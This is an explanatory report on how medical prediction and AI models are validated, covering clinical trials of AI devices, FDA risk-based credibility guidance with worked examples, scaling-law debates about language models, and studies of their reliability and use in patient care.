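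Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a trial that randomly gives some clinicians, but not others, access to the model. In the radiotherapy example, about 60 percent of patients would survive without the model and 50 percent with it, so a large enough trial would expose the harm whatever the AUC. Researchers can also randomize the response to a prediction, which tests whether acting on it helps, something the prediction's accuracy cannot establish. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (2024) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which took consenting women with a clear mammogram but a high AI score and randomly assigned them to get an MRI scan or not. The main outcome is the number of advanced breast cancers after 27 months.

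### Three devices out of 1,357

Few medical AI products have evidence of this kind. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 (2.5 percent) to registered prospective trials, and they class four of those trials as retrospective in their own breakdown. Twelve devices had posted results. Only three devices were tested on a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute.

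Developers have little reason to do more. Most of these devices reached the US market by being substantially equivalent to an earlier product, a route that does not require a new trial. Trials are expensive, and the software may be out of date by the time one ends.

The count probably understates the evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in the agency's summaries, but could not open some of the links and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They list no trial run solely in one country outside the United States. MASAI therefore appears to be missing, although it is on the same public register and tested a product that the agency has cleared. Its main outcome might not have qualified as patient-centered anyway, because an interval cancer is a diagnosis, not a death or disability.

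*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), an earlier review that used a different method, also found few trials. It found reports of randomized trials for six of 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. Not every device needs one, since researchers can check a program that measures the size of a heart chamber against careful measurements by hand. But a program that influences who gets a second reader, a scan or a treatment can change what happens to patients, and most hospitals that buy one have no public trial that measured its effects.

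## US drug and device regulation: evidence in proportion to risk

Few developers of medical AI run trials like MASAI, and US regulators do not require one for every product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to match the evidence it asks for to the harm a wrong prediction could cause. It took this approach from ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard for simulations of medical devices, and in January 2025 it proposed a version for AI in drug development.

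### Finding the weakest knee implant

Other standards explain how to verify and validate a simulation. Slides from ASME's V&V 40 committee describe the standard's purpose as deciding "how much" verification and validation a model needs.

The engineer first states the question of interest, which is the real-world question someone has to answer. The engineer then defines the context of use, including what the model will predict and what other evidence people will consider. The model's risk depends on model influence, which is how much weight the prediction carries relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the harm from a wrong decision could be. A riskier model needs more rigorous checks.

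The committee's worked example is a tibial tray, the metal plate that covers the top of the shinbone in an artificial knee. Engineers from several companies presented it in NAFEMS's *Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework* (2020), and ASME (2026) published a version as a technical report. A manufacturer has to show that a new tray will not crack after years of walking, so it loads one repeatedly in a testing machine. Testing every size would be slow and expensive, so the engineers simulate the test for all the sizes and physically test only the one with the highest peak stress.

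The question of interest is whether the new tray design resists fatigue. The model only selects the size to test, but it still has considerable influence because testing the wrong size would not reveal the model's mistake. A weaker size could then reach patients, and a broken tray may mean another operation. The engineers use the risk rating to choose how rigorous to be on each of 13 "credibility factors", which cover verification, validation and the relevance of the tests to the context of use.

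The accuracy the engineers need depends on how much peak stress differs between sizes. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Finite Element Analysis (FEA) of Metallic Orthopaedic Total Knee* reports how one laboratory's simulated stresses compared with strain-gauge measurements. The simulation was 6.8 percent too low at one point on the tray and 3.1 percent too high at another. If a model predicted peak stresses of 400 megapascals for one size and 385 for the next, errors this large could reverse the order if they varied between sizes. But if the model were 6.8 percent too low for every size, the engineers would still choose the right tray. They therefore need to validate the ranking more than the stresses. If the predicted stresses for two sizes are too close to rank, they can test both.

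### One model, two levels of risk

The same model can carry different risks in different uses. Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, simulated a bending test on the titanium plates that surgeons attach to broken ribs. In one use, a manufacturer adds screw holes to a plate and relies on the simulation alone to show that the plate performs as well as before. In the other, the manufacturer introduces pre-curved plates and also tests them physically. Park and Lee rated the decision consequence as medium in both uses, but rated the model's influence as high in the first and medium in the second.

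They then chose a grade for each of 23 factors, counting subdivisions separately. For instance, they used several test samples, but too few for reliable statistics, which is the middle of three grades. They tested only one loading condition, which is the lowest of three. For simplicity, they set the grades for the riskier use and applied them to both, so the two uses differed mainly in how closely the simulation had to match the measurements.

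The simulation agreed with the bending tests to within 5 percent. It predicted that the extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2 percent, but nobody tested a plate with them. Because the predicted change is much smaller than the model's possible error, the conclusion depends on the error being almost identical for the two designs. Park and Lee acknowledge that a physical test would provide further evidence.

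### Guidance for simulations

The FDA built V&V 40 into its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The guidance has nine steps (Pathmanathan, 2024). In the first three, the company defines the model's use and the risk. In the next three, it plans its evidence and explains why that evidence should be enough, ideally after discussing the plan with the FDA. In the last three, it carries out the plan, judges the results and writes a report.

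V&V 40 assumes that engineers can compare a model with well-controlled bench tests. The FDA also accepts other evidence, such as measurements in living subjects or comparisons with population data. It recommends that every application cover code verification, numerical error and some evidence that the model reproduces real behavior.

The guidance applies only to models based on physics or other first principles. If a company trains a neural network to imitate a simulation, the guidance covers the simulation but not the network. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, had objected to such a division in its comments on the draft. It wanted the FDA to consider a model's context instead of its type, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

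### Choosing who can go home

The FDA's 2025 proposal, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but excludes drug discovery. It sets out a seven-step framework and illustrates the first three steps with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home.

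Step 1 is to state the question, in this case who can safely skip inpatient monitoring. Step 2 is to define the context of use. The model will predict each participant's risk of the reaction from laboratory results and other information collected before the dose, and its prediction alone will determine who stays for monitoring. Step 3 is to rate the risk of using the model. Its influence is high because nothing else affects the decision, and the consequence of a wrong prediction is high because someone could have the reaction at home without proper treatment, so the overall risk is high.

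In the FDA's other example, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The consequence of a mistake is again high, since a wrong volume could lead to a medication error. But staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch, so the model has little influence and the overall risk is medium. A company can lower a model's risk rating by collecting other evidence.

The FDA doesn't develop its examples further because the right checks depend on the details of each project. Invented numbers can illustrate what the other four steps might involve for Drug A.

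In step 4, the company writes a plan that describes the model, its data and its training, and explains how it will test the finished model on independent data. Suppose it trains the model on two earlier trials and reserves a third, with 300 participants, for the test. All 300 stayed in hospital whatever their risk, so the company knows which of them had the reaction.

Steps 5 and 6 are to carry out the plan and report the results, including any departures from the plan. Suppose the model classes 200 of the 300 participants as low risk and none of them had the reaction. The FDA asks for a confidence interval with every measure of performance. If the true risk in this group is r, the chance of seeing no reactions is

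(1 − r)²⁰⁰,

which falls to 5 percent when r is about 1.5 percent. The perfect result is therefore compatible with as many as 15 reactions for every 1,000 people sent home. To bring that limit down to 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 low-risk participants with no reactions.

Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its use. If it isn't, the FDA suggests adding other evidence to reduce the model's influence, collecting more data or testing more rigorously, adding safeguards, changing the type of model, or revising or rejecting the use. For Drug A, the company could send participants home only if a doctor also considers them low risk. It could also ask those it sends home to stay near the hospital and wear a monitor, which could help staff treat a reaction in time, though it would not prevent one.

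### What changed for AI

The FDA notes that V&V 40 was written for physics-based models. It took the question of interest, the context of use and the risk rating from that standard and replaced most of the rest.

| | Simulation | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Quality assurance and tests against known solutions | Quality assurance and correction of errors |
| Numerical error | Finer grids and solver checks | No direct equivalent |
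| Basis of the model | Effect of the main assumptions and inputs | Source, relevance and reliability of the training data |
| Validation | Comparison with physical tests or patients | Comparison with independent test data |
| Uncertainty | Uncertain inputs and measurements | Confidence intervals for performance, and how the company estimated the uncertainty of predictions |
| Amount of evidence | Grades for each factor, chosen according to risk | In proportion to risk, with no grades |

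Losing the numerical checks matters less for a trained network, which usually has no grid to refine. But training involves randomness, and Jakeman and colleagues recommended repeating it several times. The FDA says only that repeatability studies may help to measure uncertainty.

The uncertainty check is also weaker. The 1.5 percent limit for Drug A applies to the low-risk group as a whole, and a participant who barely qualified may be at much higher risk. The FDA asks how the company estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions, but doesn't ask it to test those estimates, for example by measuring their coverage.

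The FDA asks for more from AI in two other respects. If people will use the model's output to make a decision, the company should test the people and the model together, as MASAI did. If the model will stay in use, for example in a drug factory, the company should monitor its performance and repeat some of the checks after significant changes.

These recommendations include some form of all three checks for a high-risk model, but the FDA may request very little information for a low-risk one. Some engineers prefer this sliding scale to Coveney and Highfield's "if and only if". Companies are not legally required to follow the recommendations, since "should" in FDA guidance means "recommended", and they may propose another approach.

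### Still a draft

The FDA does not appear to have finalized the 2025 document. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still described it as a draft in February, as did a government listing of FDA guidance in July. Also in July, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. Tala Fakhouri, a contact named on the draft, told Bilodeau it was "unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are" for AI across the agency. In November the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework a key priority, and it now refers to AI as "super intelligence" under an executive order.

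In January, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA jointly issued ten general principles in *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They include a clear context of use, validation in proportion to risk, tests of the whole system including its human users, and regular re-evaluation. The agencies set no numerical standards and do not mention uncertainty estimates, but they present the principles as a foundation for later guidance. The EU's AI Act will not make up for most of this lack of detailed standards, because most uses of AI in developing and making medicines fall outside its requirements for high-risk systems, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

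### Devices that resemble earlier ones

AI that diagnoses patients or guides their treatment often counts as a medical device. Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different kinds of safety questions.

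Comparison with a predicate saves companies from repeating expensive studies for small improvements. It is also one reason the review of 1,357 AI devices found so few trials of their effect on patients. The comparison is useful only if the predicate was good, and small losses can accumulate. Suppose reviewers accept a new program whose sensitivity is 2 percentage points below its predicate's, because the study could not rule out a difference that small. If this happened five times in a row, sensitivity could fall from 90 to 80 percent without any single comparison looking alarming.

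Devices with the highest risk need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead take the De Novo route and then serve as a predicate for later devices.

### Planned updates

A company that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to apply again, which is awkward for software that is regularly retrained. The FDA therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and what risks they could create. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The agency issued guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and again in August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025).

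A company that plans to retrain its breast-screening program every year could promise to test each version on the same 500 stored cancers and release only a version that finds at least as many as the last. This would catch a serious decline. But if developers try ten versions and release the one with the best score, they will have used the test set for tuning and will need fresh cases. Digital twins would be even harder to fit into such a plan, because they change whenever new data arrive.

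Clearance and change plans both depend on a well-defined intended use, which is hard to specify for a model that can answer almost any question. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reported that in 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach to generative AI devices.

### Who decides how much is enough

Critics of the risk-based approach often object that its ratings rest on judgment. Park and Lee rated a second operation as a medium consequence, but another assessor could reasonably rate it high and demand stronger evidence. The FDA acknowledges that assessing model risk takes expertise and judgment from both the company and the agency.

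Model influence can be just as hard to rate. A company might argue that its model has little influence because a doctor makes the final decision. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the FDA has used similar reasoning to relax its oversight of some software whose recommendations clinicians can review for themselves. But clinicians do not always catch a model's mistakes. In the 2025 study of acute respiratory failure by Jabbour and colleagues, they made worse treatment decisions when they saw harmful predictions than when they had no AI. A company that claims low influence should therefore have to show that its users can recognize bad advice.

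Neither V&V 40 nor the FDA's guidance sets a numerical threshold. The makers of Drug A could follow all seven steps and still not know whether a possible risk of 1.5 percent was acceptable. NASA's standard for simulations is stricter because it prescribes a level of rigor for each activity at each level of risk. Linda Knudsen, one of the engineers behind the tibial-tray example, explains in *Credibility is Everything* (Baloyi, 2022) that the V&V 40 committee wanted each organization to take responsibility for determining its own risk.

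Companies also produce most of the evidence. They choose the test data, run the tests and write the report. In some cases they can keep the report on file unless the FDA asks for it. The sepsis alarm did worse in Michigan's test than in Epic's own, which shows the risk of relying on a developer's figures. As its main safeguard, the FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and planned tests with it and agree on them before seeing any results, which makes it harder to choose a favorable test afterward.

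The FDA has good reasons not to set a single threshold. The same framework has to cover a camera that checks vials and a model used to decide which trial participants can go home, and the technology is changing quickly. Even for Drug A, a 1.5 percent risk might be tolerable if the reaction were a rash but not if it could stop someone's heart. A company can still choose a threshold for its own model and justify it before testing begins.

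## Large language models as advisers

The FDA's framework begins with a stated context of use, which a large language model does not have. A doctor can ask the same model to summarize a patient's notes, suggest a diagnosis, check a dose and draft a letter to an insurer, and it answers each request in free text.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns from a huge collection of documents to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the network for good answers, such as correct solutions to science problems.

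### What each check could mean

Engineers can test a language model's software, but proving properties of its advice is much harder. A requirement for ACAS Xu was an inequality between five scores, but nobody can write one that separates sound medical advice from unsound.

People can sometimes verify a single answer instead. If a model writes a proof in a formal language, another program can check every step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) are skeptical of language models but see promise in having them propose ideas for other components to evaluate. This approach is less help with a diagnosis, because no program can check one the way it can check a formal proof.

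A large language model has to be validated separately for each intended use. Suppose a hospital finds that a model summarizes 980 of 1,000 discharge notes without a serious mistake. The note contains all the facts the model needs for a summary, but to answer a question about a drug dose, the model may have to rely on what it learned in training. The 98 percent success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it answers dose questions. Graders also have to judge free text, and they may disagree about what counts as a serious mistake.

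Coveney and Succi add that testing a model on withheld cases from the same dataset may measure memorization more than learning. The worry is reasonable for exam questions that have circulated online for years, since the training data may include copies, but it applies less to questions that researchers write from scratch.

Uncertainty quantification is difficult because a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to claims. It may split its probability between "50 milligrams twice a day" and "100 milligrams daily, in two doses", although both describe the same treatment.

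### Ten billion times the resources

Coveney and Succi argue that making language models larger can never make them reliable enough for science. They start from a 2020 paper in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how the training loss falls as a model grows. In simplified form, the relation is

ε = (N/N₀)^(−α),

where ε is the error, N is the amount of some resource, N₀ is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Dividing the error by ten takes 10^(1/α) times as much of the resource. For Monte Carlo sampling, α is 1/2, so a tenfold improvement takes 10², or 100, times as many samples. For language models, Coveney and Succi use an exponent of 0.1, which gives 10¹⁰, or ten billion.

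They call an exponent of 0.1 generous. The measured exponents were 0.075 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.05 for computation. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold improvement would take 10²⁰ times the computation.

An exponent of 0.1 is still impressive for a problem with so many dimensions. The error of a simulation on a grid of G points shrinks as G^(−p/d), where p is the order of the method and d is the number of dimensions. A second-order method therefore has an exponent of 0.67 in three dimensions but only 0.1 in 20. Coveney and Succi treat a text of 100 ten-letter words as a point in 1,000 dimensions. To match a language model's exponent of 0.1 in that many dimensions, a grid method would need to be of order 100, which they call unimaginable.

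They suggest that the exponents are low because of the way networks learn. A network's layers can turn bell-curve inputs into outputs in which extreme values are much more common, and averages of such outputs converge slowly. In one extreme example, they estimate that reaching a given accuracy would take 10,000 times as many samples as for a bell curve. They present this explanation as plausible but unproven.

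### Loss is not error

The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on treating the training loss as the error of a prediction. Coveney and Succi concede that this is "not entirely correct". They note that a slightly wrong guess about the next word is often harmless, and that pushing the loss too low can make a model worse.

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose one token in every 1,000 contains the answer to a medical question. If a better model raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9, its answers go from usually wrong to usually right. The loss on that token falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022.

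Part of the loss also cannot be removed. If a document reports the result of a coin toss, even a perfect model can give the right word a probability of only 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind allowed for this by fitting

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is now the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. On their data, no amount of resources could bring the loss below 1.69, so a tenfold cut in the whole loss was impossible and would have been the wrong goal. Only the other two terms can shrink. If developers divide the computation between parameters and data in the best way, those terms shrink with an exponent of

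(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15.

With this correction, cutting the errors tenfold would take about 3 million times the computation. That is far less than 10²⁰ times but far more than the 100 times required by Monte Carlo, so simply building larger models is still not a viable strategy.

### Better methods

A scaling law describes what happens when developers enlarge a model and keep the method the same, but in practice they also change the method. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models and proposed it as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Between the last two models it fell by only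 16 percent, so a large gain in ability did not require anything close to a tenfold cut in loss.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the loss figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss on withheld text from OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Size alone is unlikely to explain the change, because if doubling the computation every year had produced the earlier rate, the scaling law would require a 128-fold (2⁷) increase every year to produce the new one.

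The acceleration may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used computing power it already had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement.

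Pretraining loss also does not reflect the second stage of training, as Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in a reply to Pachocki (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The table gives figures from the reply, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A higher index means a more capable model.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
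|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Coveney and Succi use GPT-4.5 as an example of diminishing returns, because it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o and brought little improvement in mathematics and science. The table partly supports them. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 scored higher after reinforcement learning had trained them to reason at length before answering. Developers did meet diminishing returns with one method, but they made further progress with another. Coveney and Succi limit their calculation to ordinary language models, though they doubt that systems built from these models will avoid the problem.

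The opposite mismatch also occurs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers noted in December that OpenAI's loss had broken its earlier trend while two capability indices had not. The researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, which the loss does not measure.

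Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable models available. Better data matters too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer model designs. This supports Coveney and Highfield's view that more data is not enough, since much of the gain came from choosing and filtering the data better.

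The scaling argument therefore does not rule out language models becoming reliable. A high capability index does not show that current models are reliable, because it does not measure how often a model will be wrong in a particular use.

### Right once or right every time

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. They ran 18 models repeatedly and counted how often each was right on a single try and how often it was right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

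The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they were consistently right on only 85.8 percent of the families. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right on 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Given several tries, all five could find a right answer in every family, so their lower scores for consistency were not due to a lack of ability.

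Some of this gap arises because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of questions. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer four questions in a row correctly 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). A doctor who asked it 20 questions in a day would have a 46 percent chance of receiving at least one wrong answer.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the test is harder than a random set of easy questions and these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. The result is therefore less worrying for a hospital that plans to use a model only on written notes than for one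 that plans to show it scans.

### Guessing

An adviser that is sometimes wrong is safer if it admits when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

The rates differ widely between models. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, but 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

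Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, the first model answers 59 percent wrongly (about 24) and declines 16, while the second answers 4 percent wrongly (about two) and declines 38. A doctor would have much better reason to act on an answer from the second model.

The guessing rate can mislead when the models differ in how many questions they answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, a model that answers 95 correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives three wrong answers, while one that answers 50 correctly and guesses on 11 percent of the rest gives five or six. A buyer therefore needs both the guessing rate and the share of given answers that are wrong, measured on the kind of question that staff will ask.

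### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy estimates the uncertainty of a single free-text answer. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a test of it in *Nature* in 2024. The method is to put the same question to the model several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how evenly they are spread among the groups. Two answers go in the same group if a language model classifies each as implying the other.

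Suppose a doctor asks for the most likely cause of a patient's low sodium, and the program collects ten answers. Seven blame a diuretic, in various words, two blame heart failure and one blames an adrenal disorder. The groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80 nats.

A nat is the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy would have been zero if all ten answers had meant the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if they had all meant different things. The method compares meanings because grouping by exact wording would also have given 2.3 for ten differently phrased answers that all named the diuretic as the cause.

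An entropy of 0.80 is not a probability of error, so a hospital would have to check how often the model was right on past questions with similar entropy. It could then use conformal prediction, as TRUECAM does, to choose a cutoff above which the model declines to answer. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the entropy. If the model gives a particular answer 10 percent of the time, ten samples have a 35 percent chance of missing it.

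The more serious limit is that the method detects only errors that vary from one sample to the next. If the training documents mostly repeat an outdated dose, the model may give that dose ten times out of ten, and the entropy is then zero even though the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for arbitrary mistakes and did not expect it to catch those a model has learned systematically. An ensemble of networks trained on the same reactor data has the same weakness. Finding such errors requires an outside source, such as a current drug reference or a patient's later test results.

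### Language models in patient care

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), one of the largest studies in live care, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care chain in Nairobi. Some clinicians had access to a tool called AI Consult and others did not. The tool used an OpenAI model to review the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal based on the severity of any problems it found. Independent doctors who reviewed records of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

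This study is better evidence than an exam score because clinicians used the advice on real patients. However, OpenAI helped run the study. Reviewers also judged the care from written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, which could have made their care look better than it was. The study did not find a statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterward.

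Randomized studies with written cases have had mixed results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to manage five cases using either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on a marking scheme developed by experts and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

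*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) found that language models did not help members of the public identify medical conditions. The researchers gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any other source they liked. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the group without them. Participants often left out details the model needed or failed to pick out the right suggestion from its reply.

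The two tests used the same models and medical scenarios and differed only in the user. A company that validated the models on the scenarios alone would have reported an accuracy of about 95 percent for a product that did not help its users.

None of these three studies tested whether people act sensibly on a stated uncertainty. The colored signals at Penda are the closest to a stated uncertainty, and clinicians changed their decisions in response to them. But a red signal indicates how serious a possible mistake would be, not how likely the model is to be right about it. A direct test would give two randomly chosen groups of doctors the same advice, show only one group how often similar advice had been correct, and compare their patients' outcomes.
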